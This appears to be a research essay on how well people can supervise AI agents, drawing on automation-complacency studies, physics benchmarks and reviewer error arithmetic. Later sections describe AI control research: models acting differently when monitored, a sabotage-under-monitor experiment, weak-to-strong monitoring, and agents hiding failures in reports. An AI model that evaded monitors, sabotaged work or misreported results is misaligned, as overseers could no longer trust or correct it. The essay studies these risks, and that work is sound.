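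When an agent waits for an answer, its supervisor also has time for methods such as cognitive forcing. However, supervisors face work deadlines instead of a driver's deadline for taking over, and the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied described checking less under time pressure. If the user has switched off the prompts, the agent can delete something before the user has time to respond.

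A driver supervises one car, while a developer can run several agents at once. If each of ten agents asks for approval 20 times an hour, a prompt arrives every 18 seconds on average. In the original complacency experiments, people monitored poorly when they had other tasks and well when they had none, so supervising ten agents ought to be much harder than supervising one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people run three tasks at once but did not compare this with running one, so their study can't show how many of the errors came from divided attention.

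The largest difference between supervising robots and supervising AI agents is that most of an agent's actions can be undone. Programmers routinely keep old versions of their files, and a bad edit may take a minute to reverse. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its interface for outside developers appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight that nobody can reverse. Asking a person about only those eight could be a good use of human attention, but they are hard to recognise in advance. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent deleted branches of shared code after misinterpreting an instruction.

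Being able to undo a mistake also helps only after somebody notices it. If a billing program ignores refunds, a developer can correct the code in seconds, but the program may already have sent out wrong bills for months.

### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". This claim is not an experimental result. They build on Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, and note that people tend to make routine decisions quickly and without much analysis.

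They add that the damage could reinforce itself. Companies often evaluate and train agents using approval as a sign of good work. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour such output, which is harder to scrutinise.

The evidence they cite comes largely from older automation, other uses of AI such as essay writing, and users' accounts of themselves. It also includes the interview study of 17 developers that Samir Passi co-wrote. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment similarly said, "my coding skills are getting rusty". None of this measures the same people's ability to supervise an agent before and after months of doing it. The drop from 17% to 5% doesn't either, because a tester who has stopped reading by the fiftieth prompt may be fully attentive the next morning.

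Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often as part of a long plan. This is a good reason to think that supervising agents is harder, but it does not show that people get worse at it. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which could be a sign that some get better.

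Their proposed remedies could also be used to test the claim. They suggest that employers have people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and plant known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them, though they warn that this monitoring could become workplace surveillance. With its developers' consent, a company could plant the same kinds of error throughout a year while half of them spent one day a week coding without an agent. If detection fell in both groups, but by less among those who kept practising, that would be the first direct evidence that supervising agents erodes the skill it requires.

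## Which findings fail when the AI is more capable than its supervisor

In nearly all the experiments on drivers and robot operators, the supervisor could have done the machine's job. The people who hit a garbage bag on the Volvo test track knew how to steer around one, and the person with the joystick knew which cup they wanted. Researchers could therefore attribute a late or wrong response to attention, expectation or lack of time. Someone supervising an AI agent may have plenty of time, pay close attention and expect trouble, and still be unable to tell whether its work is correct.

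### Speed, volume and competence

An AI can exceed its supervisor in speed, volume of work or competence, and a remedy for one gap may do nothing for the others. Speed is the easiest to deal with because a company, unlike a driver in traffic, can largely choose how much delay to accept. For example, it can make an agent wait an hour before sending a payment.

The volume of work is harder to manage. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, measures the length of task that AI models complete half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. If reviewing a 27-hour task takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person can review about three in an eight-hour day, and a developer can easily start more than that in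 a morning. An employer can hire more reviewers or have them check a random sample. A 5% sample gives a fair estimate of how often the agent is wrong, but it leaves about 95% of the individual mistakes uncaught.

Everyday work may be harder for agents than METR's tasks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Shorter tasks would be easier to review one at a time, but that helps little when one person is running dozens of agents.

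Extra reviewers don't close a gap in competence unless they are better at the task. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of $2.33. The problems range from fluid flowing over a plate to black holes, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. An employer would need a whole physics department to check this agent by redoing its work.

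The capability gap varies by task, however. When METR tested tasks that call for judgement, its staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A supervisor who cannot check an agent's calculation may still judge better than the agent whether it was worth doing.

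Asking a person to take over from a machine, or to approve its work, is a safeguard only if the person can do the task and can recognise a failure in time to act. The machine's past reliability must also be a fair guide to its future reliability, and the machine must behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

### Doing the task without the machine

Most drivers keep their skill because they drive by hand on other days, so pilots are a harder test of whether skill survives automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight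 requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

This supports only part of Bainbridge's argument, since she expected manual control skills to fade too. The study also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at the thinking tasks. If thinking skills fade first, people who supervise agents have reason to worry, because their job depends almost entirely on those skills.

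Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

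The doctors may have lost skill or learned to wait for the AI to mark a polyp, but the study was observational and other things had changed. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 1,382 in an equal period afterwards, including those done with the AI, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had once found without it. Either the harm to the doctors' performance outweighed the AI's help, or busier clinics and different patients explain part of the fall in detection.

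People who learn a job alongside an AI may never acquire the skill themselves. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. The study covered a single session, and the gap might close with more experience. But the same may happen in physics. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, and that supervisors can no longer assign them as original research. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who would never run a plant by hand.

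Regular practice can preserve a skill, as airlines assume when they send pilots back to the simulator, but it can't raise people above human level. If an AI is right in 98% of cases and its supervisor in 75%, handing the work back to the supervisor multiplies the errors by about 12. A better solution is a fallback that need not do the task. A company can stop a misbehaving agent and keep the old version of its billing program running. Similarly, some carmakers stopped relying on the driver as the fallback and had the car stop by itself. This works wherever stopping is safe and a person or a system can detect when to stop.

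### Recognising a failure

Robot operators could often see that something was wrong, at least when a robot was stuck against a wall. The physicists who set the 50 problems had a harder job. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, all of these answers turned out to be right.

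*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) gives an apparently earlier score of nearly 90% for the same model on the full set. If the corrections account for the whole rise to 98%, then four or five of the answers marked wrong against the experts' solutions were actually right, and one was wrong. The experts were about the best supervisors available, and they were judging problems they had solved themselves. They found their mistakes only because they rechecked their work when the AI disagreed. If an expert and the AI had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check.

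*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined 250 questions from four benchmarks on which the graders, mostly software, had rejected every answer from an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had made a genuine error on only 12 of them. On 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer, for example because it did not recognise that P/(3√6) and √6P/18 are equal. On the remaining 143, the question or its official answer was faulty.

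A rejected answer to a faulty question wasn't necessarily correct, so it is fairer to count only the 107 sound questions, of which the model had answered 95 correctly. The audit covered only rejected answers, so it shows how often the graders' rejections were wrong but not how often they accepted wrong answers.

As models improve, their remaining mistakes get harder to see. In the physics study, weaker agents made some mistakes that an expert would notice at once, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, made subtler mistakes. In one case, it took its starting data from a relevant paper when the question specified different data.

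Training can make this worse. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training on human ratings of its answers. The training made the model more persuasive but no better at the tasks. Afterward, evaluators with only a few minutes per question accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often in reading comprehension and 18 points more often in programming.

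Some errors can be found without expertise, however. On one question about particle physics, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out three numbers, 48, 16 and 128. The correct answer was their sum, but in all four attempts the model added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. Someone who didn't know what the numbers meant could have caught this if they had seen the working and read the question carefully.

### When the reviewer makes things worse

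Suppose an AI is right in 980 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer flags 12 of its 20 errors (60%) and 49 of its 980 correct answers (5%). The reviewer is 12 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, but right answers are so common that 49 of the 61 flags are mistaken. If the reviewer fixes the 12 errors and replaces the 49 correct answers with wrong ones, the number of errors rises from 20 to 57.

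Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that the reviewer flags, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer flags. If the reviewer's replacements fix every flagged error and spoil every flagged correct answer, they reduce the total only when

*s × e > f × (1 − e)*

This reviewer reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than 7.7% of the time, or one case in 13. If the AI had been right in only 900 cases, the same reviewer would have cut the errors from 100 to 85. A reviewer who reduced errors with last year's model can therefore add errors with a more accurate model this year, even if they are just as good at the job.

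The result changes if a flag triggers a further check and the AI's answer stands until that check is done. The check might be a second expert's review, a measurement or a calculation by another method. If it gives the right answer in a share *q* of the flagged cases, 8 + 61 × (1 − *q*) errors remain.

| What follows a flag | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the AI's answers stand | 20 |
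| The reviewer replaces the answer | 57 |
| A further check that is right 90% of the time | 14 |
| A further check that is always right | 8 |

The further check helps if it is right in more than about 80% of flagged cases. It only needs to cover 61 cases instead of 1,000, so an employer can use a slow and careful one. Chandra and colleagues in effect ran such a check when they went back to the experts.

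In the example, all errors count equally. If a missed error did ten times as much harm as a spoiled correct answer, even the heavy-handed reviewer would be worth having, because the 12 corrections would outweigh the 49 mistakes. Reviewers also do less damage when they can only block actions, since a developer who wrongly blocks a harmless command loses a few minutes.

### Human-AI teams

Experiments on people working with AI show a similar reversal. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews,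 people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues included experiments only up to mid-2023, so the AI systems were much weaker than today's. Stronger AI outperforms people more often, which if anything strengthens the warning. But in almost all the experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, so the results are stronger evidence against that arrangement than against involving people in the work. Human-AI pairs also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

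More careful ways of combining human and AI judgment seem to lose less of the AI's accuracy. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. The clinician and the AI each gave an independent opinion, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians did better with the AI, averaging 85% when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the teams, so there was no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI's accuracy.

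A person may be worth involving even without improving average accuracy, because they may know something about the patient that isn't in the written case. None of these averages shows whether people catch the rare mistake that would kill someone. An employer who keeps a reviewer to catch such mistakes should test the reviewer on them.

### Failures that show too late

A driver or robot operator can usually see the result of a failure within seconds, but a mistake an agent makes in its first few minutes can go unnoticed until the end of the run. In the physics study, an agent using GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Largely because of this error, it solved 21 of the 50 problems with web access, compared with 26 without.

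Mitchell and colleagues add that agents may misstate what a tool returned or write reports that hide a failure, and that these errors spread through a long plan. They conclude that people need to oversee agents during the run, because reviewing the output cannot reliably catch these errors. This would be demanding, since developers rarely watch an agent work.

Even small mistakes add up when they take a long time to discover. If an agent decides 200 insurance claims a day, gets 1% of them wrong, and the first complaints arrive after 60 days, it will have made 120 mistakes before anyone knows there is a problem. The company could reduce that to 12 by limiting the agent to 20 claims a day for the first 60 days. A slow start would not help with something like the choice of a research direction, where the first evidence of a mistake may take years to arrive.

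### A track record that expires

A driver who has covered 12,000 miles in the same car knows something about how it behaves on familiar roads, but not how it will handle a new kind of hazard. The model behind an AI agent, unlike the driver's car, keeps changing. Ansari and colleagues published results for GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, and Chandra and colleagues published results for GPT-6 Astra the next month. When a new model replaces the old one, the supervisor should restart the count of tasks completed without a failure, however high it was.

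A model that succeeds at a task once can fail at it on another attempt. After Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions from one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in 78.7% of its attempts but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four tries.

An old track record can also make people too wary. Kagan-Kans reports that the physicist Suvrat Raju gave an AI model one of his unpublished problems in about May 2026, and it failed. By September, leading models could solve about 60% of a collection of such problems, and soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of them. A physicist who had given up on AI for good in May would have made the error called disuse, which is rejecting a tool that works.

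AI developers have an advantage over carmakers because they can run a new model on thousands of stored tasks before anyone relies on it. They can collect in a day a performance record that would take one supervisor years. That record is useful only if the stored tasks resemble the real ones and the model behaves the same way on both.

### Behaviour under observation

Research on trust in cars and robots rarely mentions that a machine might behave differently when someone is checking it. Cruise control, for example, brakes the same whether or not the driver is watching. An exception came to light in 2015, when US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust fully only then. Engineers programmed that difference deliberately, but an AI model can learn one in training without anyone intending it.

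Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The institute also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

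This undermines calibration because the cost-of-checking rule assumes a single chance of failure, *p*. If a model behaves differently when watched, it has two, and the supervisor sees only the one that applies when it is watched. Failure training and displays of past accuracy would then teach people a precise but wrong value. However, the finding is that this happens only sometimes, and the institute still considers monitoring useful. Safeguards that restrict what an agent can access also keep working whether or not it can tell it is being watched.

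### Checking without being able to do the work

A supervisor can check some of an agent's work without being able to do it, just as someone who couldn't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, in some cases after a prompt from a person with no formal mathematical expertise. One is the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns the point at which a random network first forms an infinite cluster. There is a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. The supervisor doesn't have to follow the argument, but somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

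Software tests give weaker protection of the same kind, since they cover only what somebody thought to test. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggested that thinking of the right test still takes some of the knowledge needed to write the code.

People also make mistakes when they define what counts as correct. Across the six benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, 194 of the 308 apparent failures (63%) came from faulty questions or faulty official answers. One question about a magnetic material left out a convention, so two reasonable readings gave energies that differed by a factor of four. An agent given a specification like that could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

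This reply is much weaker for tasks that have no easy test. For example, nobody can run a program to find out whether a business strategy is sound. As of late 2026, AI models also seem weakest compared with people on these tasks, so the capability gap may be smallest where checking is hardest, though this may change with later models.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

If people can't keep up with reviewing an AI's work, another AI can help. Using one advanced AI agent to monitor another is already typical, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Developers may choose a weaker model as the reviewer, for instance because they know it better and trust it more. Several experiments have measured how well this works.

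In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tested how well weaker AI models could oversee stronger ones in four games. They measured the gap between the models in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker model succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate, 13.5% in a party game about hidden identities, 10.0% in finding flaws planted in code and 9.4% in a war game. At the same gap in chess, the weaker player can expect about 9% of the points.

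These games are a severe test because the stronger model was trying to win every time, while most of an agent's real mistakes are not attempts to deceive. The games are therefore a poor guide to ordinary errors, but they give good reason not to assume that a weaker judge will cope with an agent that does work against its supervisor.

How developers use the weaker model also matters a lot. In *Ctrl-Z* (2025), Aryan Bhatt and colleagues told a strong model to sabotage system-administration tasks while a weaker, trusted model looked for suspicious actions. When an action looked risky, the software got several more proposals from the strong model and used them to choose a safer action or raise the alarm. Sabotage succeeded in 7% of attempts, compared with 58% under an earlier method, and the strong model's performance on honest work fell by about 5%.

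In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), Neil Kale and colleagues found that weaker models could reliably monitor stronger agents if the software divided the record of the agent's actions into manageable parts. When they added human reviewers, the reviewers helped most if they saw only the cases the AI monitor had already flagged. This raised the share of misbehaviour caught by about 15% with false alarms held at 1%. It resembles the further check in the override example, but with the roles reversed, since the software flags the case and a person examines it.

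Adding AI reviewers gives less protection than it appears to if they make the same mistakes. Two independent reviewers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%, but two that miss the same errors would still miss 20%. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A company would therefore do better to combine different kinds of checks than to use several copies of the same one.

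AI help could also depend on what the reviewer knows. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proposes software that warns people more often in subjects where they say they are weak. For a user profile strong in computing, it warned on 1 of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. Such warnings might have helped the developer who released a feature in an unfamiliar programming language. The test shows that the warnings follow the profile, but it had no human users, so it doesn't show whether people would act on them.

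### Setting goals and limits

A supervisor can also decide what the agent is for and what it may never do, without directing each step. If a purchasing agent can spend at most $1,000 a day and someone checks the accounts every week, it can waste no more than $7,000 between checks, no matter how much better it negotiates than its supervisor. Factories rely on the same principle when they limit how hard a cobot can press.

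Enforcing a limit like this doesn't require judging the agent's work, so it holds up better than any kind of review when the agent is more capable than its supervisor. But it covers only the harms that somebody foresaw. The spending cap would not stop the agent from signing a bad ten-year contract with a small first payment. Tight limits also cost money, because they keep the agent from doing useful work.

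People currently have the strongest claim to know better than the AI when it comes to choosing goals. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents asked to invent physics problems dwell on details physicists find dull and are poor at switching to a better question when the first proves too hard. Ansari and colleagues have set agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics but have not yet fully solved any that way.

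Even this advantage is hard to measure without relying on the people who are supposed to have it. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and they were probably right. But if a model someday designed an evaluation too good for its judges to appreciate, they would at first give it the same low mark, as the physicists did with GPT-6 Astra's correct answers.
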